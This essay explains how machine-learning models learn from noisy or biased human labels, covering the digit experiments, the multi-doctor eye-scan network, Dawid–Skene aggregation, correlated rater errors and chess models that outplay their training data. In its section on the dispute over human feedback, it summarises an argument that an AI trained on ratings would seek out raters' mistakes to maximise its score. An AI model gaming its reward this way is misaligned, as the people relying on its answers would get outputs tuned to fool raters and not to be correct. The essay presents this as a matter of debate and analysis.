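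Close to the limit, the number of labels needed rises very steeply, because the information in a label shrinks roughly with the square of the correct label's lead. Rolnick and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. To read 90% of digits correctly, their network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. The total rose from 22,000 labels to 510,000, or 23 times as many for the same accuracy. By the information formula, the two sets contain as much information as about 290 and 365 correct labels, which is fairly close agreement for a rule this simple.

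Cheap, careless raters can therefore be a better purchase than careful ones. If a careful rater costs ten times as much as one who is wrong half the time, the careless one gives more information for the money. This holds only if there are enough images to label and the careless rater's mistakes are spread evenly.

### Eye scans and thirty-one doctors

The second half of *Who Said What* uses real raters. Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and doctors screen for it by grading photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale, from no disease to the most severe form. The training set contained 126,522 images. Fifty-four ophthalmologists, some in their last year of training, graded them, and most graded only a small fraction.

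Two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time. About half of all training grades were "no disease", so two people grading at random in the same proportions would still agree about 35% of the time. A doctor who saw the same image again later repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. Random error explains why doctors disagree with their own earlier grades, and individual bias explains the further drop from 70.7% to 55.4%, but neither figure measures the errors that doctors share.

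The usual approach is to average the grades an image has received and train a network to predict the average. When only a few doctors have graded each image, that average depends partly on which doctors they were, and the network can't distinguish a strict doctor's habits from random error. Guan and colleagues instead trained one network with 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the others together. The outputs share every layer except the last, so they all use the same analysis of the image. For each training image, the researchers corrected only the outputs of the doctors who had graded it. For a new image, the network averages its 31 predicted grades to produce its final grade.

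In a second stage, the researchers fixed the 31 outputs and learned how much weight to give each one. For every training image, they set aside the outputs of the doctors who had graded it and adjusted the weights on the rest so that the weighted average came closer to the grades those doctors had given. A doctor's output therefore gains weight if it helps predict other doctors' grades, and gains more if its errors differ from those of the other outputs. The procedure needs no answer key, but because it rewards agreement, a doctor who was right about something that all the others got wrong would lose weight.

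Guan and colleagues wanted better labels for the test set than for the training set. Three retina specialists graded each of the 3,547 test images and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The researchers removed these specialists' grades from the training data, so the network had never learned from the people who labeled the test set.

| What the network learned to predict | Test images given the wrong grade |
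|---|---|
| The doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| The average after correcting for each doctor's estimated reliability | 23.74% |
| 31 doctors separately, all with equal weight | 21.86% |
| 31 doctors separately, one learned weight each | 20.58% |
| 31 doctors separately, weights that vary with the image | 20.63% |

Each figure is an average over ten training runs. The best method made about 115 fewer mistakes than the baseline on the 3,547 images, and most of the gain came from predicting each doctor's judgements separately. Letting each doctor's weight vary with the image did not help, although the researchers had thought that some doctors might be better with certain cameras or grades of disease.

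Another comparison supports the idea that more detailed reports make better training data. Clinics often need to know only whether the disease is serious enough to refer the patient to a specialist. A network trained on yes-or-no answers to that question was wrong for 11.27% of the test images, while one trained on all five grades was wrong for 9.92%, even though the test covered only the yes-or-no question.

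On the eye scans, a network trained on the doctors' separate opinions came closer to the specialists' consensus than one trained on the doctors' average. The results do not show that a network outperformed the doctors whose labels it learned from, because Guan and colleagues give no error rate for the doctors on the test images. The 55.4% agreement cannot replace that error rate, because it compares the doctors with each other and not with the specialists. The specialists' consensus is also a judgement, so if they share a misconception with ordinary ophthalmologists, the test will count it as correct.

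### Errors with a pattern

The 90% limit for digits assumes that errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. Priebe and colleagues also tried the opposite extreme, making every wrong label the next digit up, so that a mislabelled 4 was always a "5". The limit then falls to 50%, because beyond that point "5" is the most common label for a 4. Rolnick and colleagues tried mixtures between these extremes, with 20 added labels for each correct one. Their network did about as well as with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one.

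Mutual information is misleading when most labels are wrong in the same way. If 80% of labels are one digit too high, each label still carries 1.80 of a possible 2.30 nats, so about 1.3 of them carry as much information as one correct label. Someone who knew the pattern could correct for it, but a network trained with only these labels will classify nearly every 4 as a 5.

Unequal error rates can make a model less accurate even when both rates are below 50%. If raters miss 40% of sick patients but wrongly flag only 10% of healthy ones, a patient who is 60% likely to be sick will get the label "sick" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. A model that picks the more common label will therefore predict "healthy". It will make this mistake for everyone whose true probability of being sick is between 50% and 80%. Gábor Lugosi worked out in 1992 how much such labels can increase a model's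 errors. With these rates, the model can make up to four times as many errors as the best possible classifier, however much data it has.

In all of these examples, the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Real raters find some images harder than others, and they may follow a rule that is wrong for a certain kind of image. Suppose raters label every 7 with a bar through its stem as a "1". If a tenth of the digits are 7s and a fifth of those have a bar, only 2% of the labels are wrong, but the network will learn the raters' rule exactly. Its test error would rise by about 2 percentage points, more than the 1.28 points caused by corrupting half of all labels at random. If the same raters had also labelled the test set, the mistake wouldn't show up in the test error.

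The limit therefore has to hold separately for each kind of image that the network can tell apart. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise*, using artificial clusters of points in a plane. Errors did the most harm when they fell on the clearest cases, far from the border between two classes, and always favoured the most plausible wrong class. Such errors reduced accuracy significantly when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong. Mislabelling borderline points did less harm. This suggests that doctors' disagreements about ambiguous scans are a smaller problem than agreement on a wrong reading of a clear one.

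The effect was much weaker on real photographs. Oyen and colleagues mislabelled CIFAR-10 images according to their visual similarity to other classes, and compared this with errors that depended only on the class. They used four training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. With 20% of labels wrong, accuracy averaged over their settings was 88.2% for the similarity-based errors and 88.5% for the class-based ones. With 40% wrong, it was 77.3% and 78.3%. Errors that depend on the image are evidently not always very harmful.

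Better algorithms offer limited help. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that when there are two classes and labelling errors may depend on the image, even the best method has a worst-case error proportional to the share of wrong labels. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that training as if all labels were correct is close to the best any method can guarantee.

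Simulated errors are convenient, but the survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) warns that they do not adequately represent the mistakes people make. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), researchers collected real human errors by paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR images, whose correct labels were already known.

There is some evidence that networks learn real raters' mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021), Curtis Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels of well-known test sets. According to VentureBeat's *MIT study finds systematic labeling errors in popular AI benchmark datasets*, they then looked only at images whose original label had been wrong. The models that matched the original labels best did worst on the corrected ones. This is partly because a prediction cannot match two different labels. But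 a model cannot predict a purely random error on an image it has never seen, so if some models match the wrong labels better than others do, the errors probably follow a pattern those models have learned.

### The dispute over human feedback

These experiments have become part of an argument about *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the pessimistic case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. In item 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings therefore includes those errors, and a system that learns the ratings faithfully will learn where people give high scores by mistake. If it then maximises its score, it will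 seek out those cases.

Zack M. Davis replied in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir. Simplicia grants that the argument sounds plausible as philosophy but cannot reconcile it with the digit experiments, in which a network did well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings should lead to human extinction and not to slightly worse performance. She also points out that a similar argument from first principles would have predicted that neural networks always overfit, since far more functions generalize badly than well. Doomimir insists that goodness is different and says he has evidence, but the doorbell rings before he can present it.

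Simplicia's example is weaker than it sounds, because two of the twenty noisy labels are correct by luck. That makes three correct labels out of 21, compared with two for each wrong digit. She adds the condition that the correct label must be more common than any wrong one. Yudkowsky claims that this condition fails for some kinds of answer, because most raters prefer the wrong one. Rolnick and colleagues did not test that situation. The errors in their labels did not depend on the image, and they state that their results concern unreliable labels, not labels chosen by an adversary.

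The digits may be too reassuring for two further reasons. First, errors made by a minority of raters don't affect a network that picks the most common label, but they do shift an average of numerical scores. If a fifth of raters give ten extra points to any answer that sounds confident, that answer's average score rises by two points, enough to put it ahead of an answer that is one point better. Second, nobody picks digits to exploit a rater's mistake, so the barred-7 rule affects only the 2% of images that happen to be barred 7s. In RLHF the model writes its own answers, and if some kind of wrong answer scores higher than the right one, training will make that kind more common.

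However, Yudkowsky's conclusion is about a system that learns the ratings perfectly and maximises them perfectly, and real training falls well short of both. Much of the error in human ratings is random, or is made consistently by only a minority of raters. When raters choose between answers, the network can learn the majority's choice despite these errors. The digit experiments cannot show how much of the remaining error most raters share, or how strongly training a chatbot amplifies it.

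## Crowds of mixed skill and no answer key

The networks in the digit experiments weighted every label equally. Real raters differ in skill, and a good rater's label should count for more than a careless one's. The usual way to find the good raters is to compare their labels with the correct answers, but anyone who had those would train the model on them instead. In 1979 two statisticians published a partial solution to this problem.

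### Five anaesthetists and forty-five patients

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked with ratings of 45 patients awaiting surgery. Five anaesthetists read a standard form about each patient and assigned the patient's health to one of four categories, but nobody knew which category was correct. One anaesthetist went through all the forms three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings.

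The algorithm estimates two things in turn, the patients' categories and the raters' reliability, and uses each estimate to improve the other:

1. Guess the answers by vote. If five of a patient's seven ratings are "2" and two are "3", the patient starts out as 71% category 2 and 29% category 3.
2. Draw up a table of confusions for each rater. It gives, for patients who seem to be in category 2, the share that this rater put in categories 1, 2, 3 and 4, and likewise for the other categories. A patient who is 71% likely to be in category 2 counts as 0.71 of a patient. The same count shows how common each category is.
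3. Re-estimate each patient's category from the tables, using the formula below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

**probability of category k ∝ (frequency of k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …**

Here y₁ is the first rater's rating, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the entry in that rater's table for giving this rating when the truth is k. Dividing each product by the total over all four categories gives a probability. Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM, and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

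Unlike a vote, the tables can correct for a rater's habits. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a modern version of the model to the same data. They estimated that one anaesthetist gave a "3" to 31% of the patients who belonged in category 2. Since category 2 is also almost three times as common as category 3, a patient with a "3" from this person alone has a 53% probability of belonging in category 2 and a 37% probability of belonging in category 3. If the same rating comes from the anaesthetist who read the forms three times, the probability of category 3 is 71%. With all seven ratings combined, hardly any uncertainty remained for 40 of the 45 patients.

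Multiplying the entries in step 3 is valid only if raters err independently given the truth. Once we know that a patient belongs in category 2, one rater's mistake must not help us predict whether another rater made the same one. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption. It is doubtful even for the original data, in which three of the seven ratings came from one person reading the same form. Anything on the form that misled that person the first time probably did so again. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) concedes that the model simplifies reality but still calls it a "workhorse".

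Full tables also need a lot of data. With four categories, each rater's table contains 12 free numbers, so the tables for the five anaesthetists contain 60, and the data set has only 315 ratings to estimate them from. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small data sets. The simplest alternative gives each rater a single number, the probability of being right.

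### One good rater and two poor ones

Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions and err independently. One is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. A majority vote is correct in three situations:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4%.
- The good rater and exactly one of the others are right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%.
- The good rater is wrong and the other two are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%.

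The total is 79.2%, so the pooled judgement is worse than the best rater alone.

Weighting the votes solves this. By Bayes' rule, a vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by p/(1 − p). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each vote should have a weight of

**log(p/(1 − p))**

The good rater's weight is 2.20 and the other two have 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, so the good rater always outvotes them. The weighted vote is therefore right 90% of the time, which matches the good rater and beats the majority vote. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. Pooling is more useful when the other raters are better. If the other two were each right 80% of the time, they could together outvote the good rater, and the weighted vote would be right 92.8% of the time, more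 often than any rater alone.

These weights require knowing each rater's accuracy, and if errors are independent, the rates at which raters agree are enough to work it out. Let s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for someone who is always right. Two raters then agree with probability (1 + s₁s₂)/2. In the example, the good rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, and the two poor raters agree with each other on 52%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives c₁₂ = s₁s₂, and likewise for the other pairs, so

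**s₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃) = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8**

This means the first rater is right 90% of the time, and we can calculate this without looking up any answers. The agreement rates would be the same if each rater's rates of right and wrong answers were swapped. Starting from a majority vote assumes that this is not the case.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's algorithm with a majority vote in a simulation with twelve raters, two of them adversarial. With three labels per item, the majority vote was right 81.2% of the time and the algorithm 88.2%. Replacing the two adversaries with mediocre raters narrowed the gap from 7 points to about 3. Much of the benefit therefore came from discounting raters who were usually wrong.

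The probabilities these methods produce need more caution than their answers. Suppose seven of ten raters say yes and three say no, and each is right 80% of the time. Using the vote share as the probability of yes gives 70%. If the raters err independently, the correct figure is 99.6%, because each of the four extra yes votes multiplies the odds by four. If they tend to make the same mistakes, 99.6% is too high. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found that majority vote was underconfident, while Dawid and Skene's method and similar ones were overconfident.

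### Cheap labels in 2008

Interest in these methods grew when companies and researchers began to hire large numbers of strangers online. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. In one task, which cost two dollars for 7,000 ratings, workers rated how much anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise a headline expressed, and how positive it was overall.

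On average, the mean of four workers' ratings correlated with the experts' ratings as well as a single expert's did. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and for fear even ten were slightly too few. In another task, workers chose which sense of "president" a sentence used. The majority's choice differed from the experts' label in only one of 177 sentences, where the experts had wrongly labelled the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

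Snow and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict the headline ratings. For five of the seven scales, a model trained on one worker rating per headline did better on average than a model trained on one expert's ratings. They suggest this was because several workers contributed to each set of ratings, so each worker's bias affected the model less than the single expert's did.

### Learning whom to trust during training

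Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels for each item, and many data sets have only one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get round this by estimating the raters' skill while fine-tuning a language model, that is, while training an existing model further on a particular task. They assume that each label comes either from the answer the model would give or from a blind guess among the K options:

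**P(label) = β × P(model gives this answer) + (1 − β)/K**

Each rater has an expertise score, β, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model and all the βs together to make the labels as probable as possible. If a rater's labels usually fit what the model has learned from everybody's labels, β rises. If they don't, β falls and the rater's labels lose influence. For example, if the model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and a rater says "no", the label has 78% of its normal influence on the model when the rater's β is 0.9, and 4% when it is 0.1. Like the eye-scan network with an output for each doctor, the method requires a record of who gave each label, but no information about who is good.

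Their best-known test set contains comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which 4,048 workers had labelled as personal attacks or not. Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least, and the second group did barely better than chance. The table shows the accuracy of a small language model (250 million parameters) after different kinds of training on the same labels. It also shows the model's accuracy after training on the reference labels, as a ceiling.

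| Data set | All labels, equal weight | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Toxic comments | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| Film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

On personal attacks, REALM recovered most of the accuracy lost to bad labels. It still reached 92.4% with a single label per comment, where voting is impossible and ordinary training gave 84.7%. But picking raters from the two extremes of a crowd creates the differences in skill that the method exploits. REALM gained 8.9 points over equal weighting, and Dawid and Skene's algorithm already gained 7 of them. The model also does not outperform the best raters in its pool, some of whom agreed with the reference labels every time.

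REALM brought no gain on the Reddit comments. Ghiasvand and colleagues had included them as a control because the 82 raters were trained and about equally skilled, and estimating raters' weights can't help when they all deserve the same weight. All four methods still ended up around nine points below the ceiling, so equally skilled raters can leave a good deal of error in the labels.

Another limitation is that each rater has a single β for all questions within a task. A chemist who is excellent at chemistry but guesses about law will get an average score, which is too low for chemistry and too high for law.

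### When agreement looks like skill

Everything so far relies on the assumption that raters who know the answer agree with one another, while those who don't know it make different mistakes. If the unskilled raters share a mistake, they agree as well.

Suppose the same three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, but the two poor ones now follow the same rule of thumb and always give the same answer. Out of 100 questions, the pair is right on 60 and wrong on 40. The good rater is right on 54 of those 60 and 36 of those 40. The pair wins every vote in step 1 of the algorithm, so in step 2 it appears to be right 100% of the time. The good rater agrees with the pair on 54 questions where all three are right and 4 where all three are wrong, and so appears to be right 58% of the time. Re-estimating the answers changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with answers that are 60% correct.

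Much weaker sharing does damage too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two raters with error rates e₁ and e₂ are wrong together, if ρ is the correlation between their errors:

**P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂))**

For the two poor raters this is 0.16 + 0.24ρ. The table uses the square-root formula above to calculate the accuracy that the agreement rates would imply. In every row, the specialist's true accuracy is 90% and the others' is 60%, and the specialist's errors remain independent of theirs.

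| Questions in 100 that both poor raters get wrong | Correlation of their errors | How often they agree | Apparent accuracy of the specialist | Apparent accuracy of each poor rater | Accuracy of the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 52% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 19 | 0.125 | 58% | 70% | 70% | 77% |
| 25 | 0.375 | 70% | 63% | 82% | 72% |
| 40 | 1 | 100% | 58% | 100% | 60% |

Three more shared mistakes in a hundred questions are enough to make the specialist look no better than the other two. A correlation of 0.125 is not unusual, at least among language models. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 of them judge whether claims were true, and their errors correlated at about 0.25. In some comparisons, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

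More data would not help, because the ratings in the last row are exactly what two perfect raters and a mediocre third would produce. Researchers have proved more generally that unlabelled data cannot show which teacher to trust.

REALM showed the same weakness in one of its own simulations, where one rater was right 90% of the time and all the others only 10%. When questions had four or five options, the others' wrong answers were spread across them and the method usually found the good rater. But when a question has only two options, all the wrong answers are the same. With two such raters against the good one, REALM reached 65.2% on a two-option test of everyday physics, close to the ceiling of 67.7%. With nine against one it fell to 43.6%, worse than tossing a coin. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute this to the mixture formula, which is poor at separating skill from guessing when there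 are only two options. REALM still did surprisingly well when outnumbered two to one, probably because the language model already had some knowledge of the subject before training and so favoured the good rater.

Many projects nevertheless use agreement to judge raters, often with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. If yes and no are equally common in the last row of the table, the two poor raters have a kappa of 1 with each other and 0.16 with the specialist. Dropping the rater with the lowest agreement would therefore remove the only one who knows the subject.

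The review *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) warns that a homogeneous group of experts may agree closely but amplify its common biases. Another review, *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025), describes a study that compared raters with experts' labels and found that high agreement sometimes hid poor judgements, especially where raters shared biases or lacked knowledge of the subject. It also reports, more favourably, that two experts raised their kappa from 0.486 to 0.851 by discussing the cases they had disagreed on. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but the higher kappa is weak evidence of that, because people who have just settled their differences will agree whether or not they settled them correctly.

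Contradictory answers can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues put opposite claims to each model separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two raters both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. This check catches carelessness and a habit of saying yes, but it misses people who hold a consistent false belief, such as those who think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and therefore deny that Harrisburg is.

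### What a few checked answers repair

Looking up even a few answers helps, because it measures accuracy directly. If someone checks 20 random questions in the worst case above, the specialist will be right on about 18 and each member of the pair on about 12. Weights based on those counts are again 2.20 and 0.41, and the vote's accuracy returns to 90%.

Fewer checks are needed if they are limited to questions on which the raters disagree. The specialist and the pair differ on 42 questions in 100, and the specialist is right on 36 of those. If five of these questions are picked at random and checked, the probability that the specialist is right on most of them is about 98%.

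Snow and colleagues tried this kind of correction on real workers. They used items with expert labels to estimate which labels each worker tended to confuse, then weighted the votes on other items accordingly. Accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points on putting events in order. Many workers had labelled only 20 items in the first task, so the estimates often used few checks per person. But the total number of checks was large, because each round of testing used expert labels for 95% of the items for calibration.

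Measuring each rater separately is not always enough. Suppose six poor raters, rather than two, follow the same rule of thumb. Each still deserves a weight of 0.41 on their own, but together their weights add up to 2.43 and they outvote the specialist, even though six copies of one opinion contain no more information than one. Preventing this requires using the checked answers to see which raters fail on the same questions. Raters who always fail together should share a single vote.

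Checks also reveal only the mistakes they cover. If the raters share an error on 2% of items, as with the barred 7s, a random sample of 20 will include none of those items about two-thirds of the time.

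## A chess model trained on weak players' games

Weighting raters by reliability requires a record of who gave each label. Language models usually learn from text with no record of who wrote it, so they imitate a mixture of good and bad authors. Chess is convenient for studying how well a model can perform by imitating such a mixture, because players have ratings and a stronger program can check their moves.

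In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. ChessFormer 1000 was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, while the limits for ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 were 1300 and 1500. An average player is rated about 1500, and someone rated 200 above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the available points in their games. Each move is a report of the player's judgement about what to play, and the target is the best move.

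The models have 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Their training data did not include board positions, the rules or players' ratings.

The researchers rated each ChessFormer by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program that can be set to play badly. They had first rated those levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142 through several hundred games against Maia, a family of Lichess bots that imitate human players. A ChessFormer lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

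When the models nearly always played their most probable move, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached about 1500 (elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000). The training data contained nobody rated above the limit, so these two models outperformed even the best players they learned from, not just the typical ones. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its players. The models' ratings came only from games against Stockfish and may not carry over exactly to human opponents, but the error would have to be several hundred points to account for ChessFormer 1000's result.

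The effect had already appeared in Maia. The first Maia bot learned only from players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently played at about 1500, which inspired the study, according to Zhang and Malach's own summary, also called *Transcendence* (2024). Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, explain the result in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* by comparing playing against the bot to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes average out.

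### Sampling temperature

A language model gives every possible next character a probability, and a program then draws one at random. A setting called the *temperature*, τ, changes the odds of this draw. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give the usual formula, in which every probability is raised to the power 1/τ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

**new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/τ)**

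Suppose three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, the program squares and rescales them, giving 66%, 24% and 11%. At 0.1, it raises them to the tenth power and rescales them, giving the first move a probability of 99.4%. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001, where the program practically always takes the most probable move, to 1.5.

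### Why imitation alone is not enough

Zhang and colleagues' first proposition is that at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator cannot beat the best player it imitates. With unlimited data the model reproduces the players' habits exactly. If 30% of them blunder in some position, the model blunders there 30% of the time. Let a move's *reward* be a number for how good it is, such as the chance of winning after it. Then

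**model's reward = average of the players' rewards ≤ best player's reward**

because an average cannot exceed its largest member. A model fitted to numerical reports can beat its typical rater by giving their mean. Two chess moves have no mean, so a model that samples moves has to play one of them, mistakes included.

Lowering the temperature leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but makes it choose the most likely move more often. Near zero, it always plays the move that the most players would choose. This amounts to a majority vote, though the winning move may have less than half the votes. The second proposition is that sampling at any temperature below some positive limit earns more than the best player if and only if always playing the top choice does. Whether the vote beats the best player depends on the mistakes the players make.

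The simplest favourable case, covered by the third proposition, is a single player whose mistakes are random. Even if the player finds the best move only 20% of the time and otherwise picks any legal move at random, the best move is still the most frequent one, just as the correct label was for the randomly mislabelled digits. A model that has learned these frequencies will play perfectly at low temperature.

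The vote can also correct mistakes that are not random, provided that the players make different ones. Zhang and Malach illustrate this with two players, each of whom has a favourite mistake. If both find the right move 40% of the time and each plays a different wrong move the other 60%, each player's most frequent move is a mistake. When their moves are pooled, the right move has 40% and each mistake has 30%, so the vote goes to the right move.

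When a model writes its moves one character at a time, sampling at low temperature only approximates taking a vote among the players. Karan and Du show that choosing the most likely next symbol at every step does not always produce the most likely whole answer. Suppose 40% of players would push a pawn (e4), 30% would play the knight move Nf3, and 30% would play another knight move, Nc3. The pawn move has the most votes, but 60% of the records continue with an "N", so the model writes "N" and must then complete a knight move that only 30% of the players would choose.

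### Where the extra strength comes from

A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and lose it through one blunder. If the vote works by removing blunders, lowering the temperature should help a lot in a few positions and very little in the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest level of Stockfish. For every move the model made, they drew another 100 moves from it at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

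On average, the low-temperature move left the model with a 39.95% chance of winning, compared with 37.80% for the alternatives. It was Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, against 22.6% for the alternatives. The average gain of 2.15 percentage points was unevenly spread, with some positions gaining more than 5. That fits the explanation, although 5 points is not a very large gain for avoiding a blunder.

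The explanation for ChessFormer 1500's failure is less certain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not a 2000-rated player with extra mistakes. If so, the games of stronger players should be less varied. The researchers sampled a million games from each data set and measured how evenly players' choices were spread over the legal moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Choices were most varied in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least varied in those of players rated up to 1500.

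The comparison covers only three models, and positions that common come mostly from openings and endgames, while many blunders happen in the middlegame. Stronger players will also choose more uniformly simply because they find the best move more often. Anderson and colleagues also report that all nine versions of Maia, including the one trained on 1900-rated players, play above the level of their training data. Maia differs somewhat from the three models compared here, because it is given the board position and each version learns from a narrow band of ratings. Still, it is hard to see why diversity would be too low at 1500 for them but not at 1900 for Maia.

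All three ChessFormers ended up near a rating of 1500, but matches in Badanin's *CHSM8* (2026) suggest that a model of their size can play better than that without seeing the board. Badanin's own model, which learned from players rated 1800 and above, beat the ChessFormer limited to 1500 by 163 games to 7, with 30 draws. It is four times as large, so its stronger training games don't account for the whole difference. But it beat Chess-GPT, which is about as large as the ChessFormers and is given the same kind of game record, by only 123 to 34, with 43 draws. These results place Chess-GPT roughly 200 points above ChessFormer 1500. The length of training might explain the ChessFormers' ceiling instead.

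Outside chess, Zhang and colleagues found that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. This confirms that low temperature removes some errors, but not that the models became better than the people who wrote their training text. The researchers also simulated five experts who labelled 10,000 examples, each using a distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on these labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

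### Ten specialists

The fourth proposition is about experts who know different things. It assumes that each expert is always right within one area and guesses uniformly at random outside it, and that the test covers at least two of these areas. A model trained on all the experts together then outperforms each of them if the temperature is low enough.

If ten specialists each know a different tenth of the topics, then on any four-option question one knows the answer and the other nine guess. The right option gets the vote of the specialist who knows and a quarter of the other nine, or (1 + 9 × 0.25)/10 = 32.5%. Each wrong option gets 9 × 0.25/10 = 22.5%. The model's top choice is therefore always right, even though each specialist would score only 32.5% on a test of all topics.

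This depends on the guessers spreading their votes evenly. Suppose people who do not know the answer choose one wrong option 40% of the time and each of the other three options, including the right one, 20% of the time. The favoured wrong option gets 0.9 × 40% = 36% of the votes and the right one gets 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%, so the top choice is always wrong. Every specialist still gets 28% of questions right. Lowering the temperature has therefore made the model worse than any of the people it learned from.

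| Temperature | Right answers if the others guess evenly | Right answers if the others favour one wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.5 | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| 0.1 | 92.9% | 7.5% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A modest preference is enough. With these numbers, the right answer falls behind once the non-specialists choose the favoured wrong option more than a third of the time, and random guessing would already give that option a quarter. The model's confidence doesn't reveal the mistake either, since the leading option has a higher probability when it is wrong (36%) than when it is right (32.5%).

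Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another when they vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a group of models on multiple-choice legal questions. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

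In Badanin's project, low temperature removed one kind of error and preserved another. The chess model was meant to follow instructions about playing style, so it needed written descriptions of how people had played. A large language model described three million examples, and a much smaller one learned to imitate those descriptions. When the small model always gave its most probable answer, it matched the large model's typical claims better than a second random sample from the large model did, because its answers no longer varied randomly. But it contradicted the record of the game as often as the large model did, in about 4.5% of descriptions, for instance by praising a sacrifice that never happened. Badanin then discarded every set of training descriptions in which an automatic check against the game had found a contradiction, about a fifth of the sets, and retrained the small model, which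 reduced the rate to 0.5%. Checking the descriptions against direct observations of the game removed errors that no choice of temperature could.

### Three ways to outperform every source

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that people who lack expertise often have the same misconceptions, but distinguish three ways a model might still outperform them. *Skill denoising* is the majority vote described above. In *skill selection*, the model answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In *skill generalization*, it combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could.

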